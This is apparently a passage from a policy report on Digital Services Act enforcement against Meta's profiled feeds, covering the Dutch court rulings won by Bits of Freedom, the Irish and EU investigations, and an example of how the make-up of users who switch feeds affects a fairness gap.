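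Courts have begun to decide how easy a control must be to use. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case that the Dutch group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to a profiled feed at the start of every session. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed when they move around the app or reopen it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta had dropped its objections to the finding of a breach for that appeal, so the judges dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. They also accepted that a small arrow opening a menu was a clear enough way to reach the non-profiled feed.

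Meta has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court. According to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), it changed its apps only for users in the Netherlands. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, opened two investigations in May 2026 (*Two investigations commenced into Meta*, 2026). By the end of July, the European Commission had not published its own interpretation of the rule on switching. The Commission's preliminary finding in November against TikTok's recommender concerns harm to mental health, not group fairness.

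Fabbri also asks whether people would use better controls if they had them. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how often users change their recommender settings, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling. For a fairness control, the overall switching rate would not be enough, because the gap also depends on who switches. If the job site had equal numbers of men and women and 20% of its users switched to level 1, the gap would be 0.16 if both groups switched at the same rate, 0.10 if all the switchers were women, and 0.22 if they were all men.
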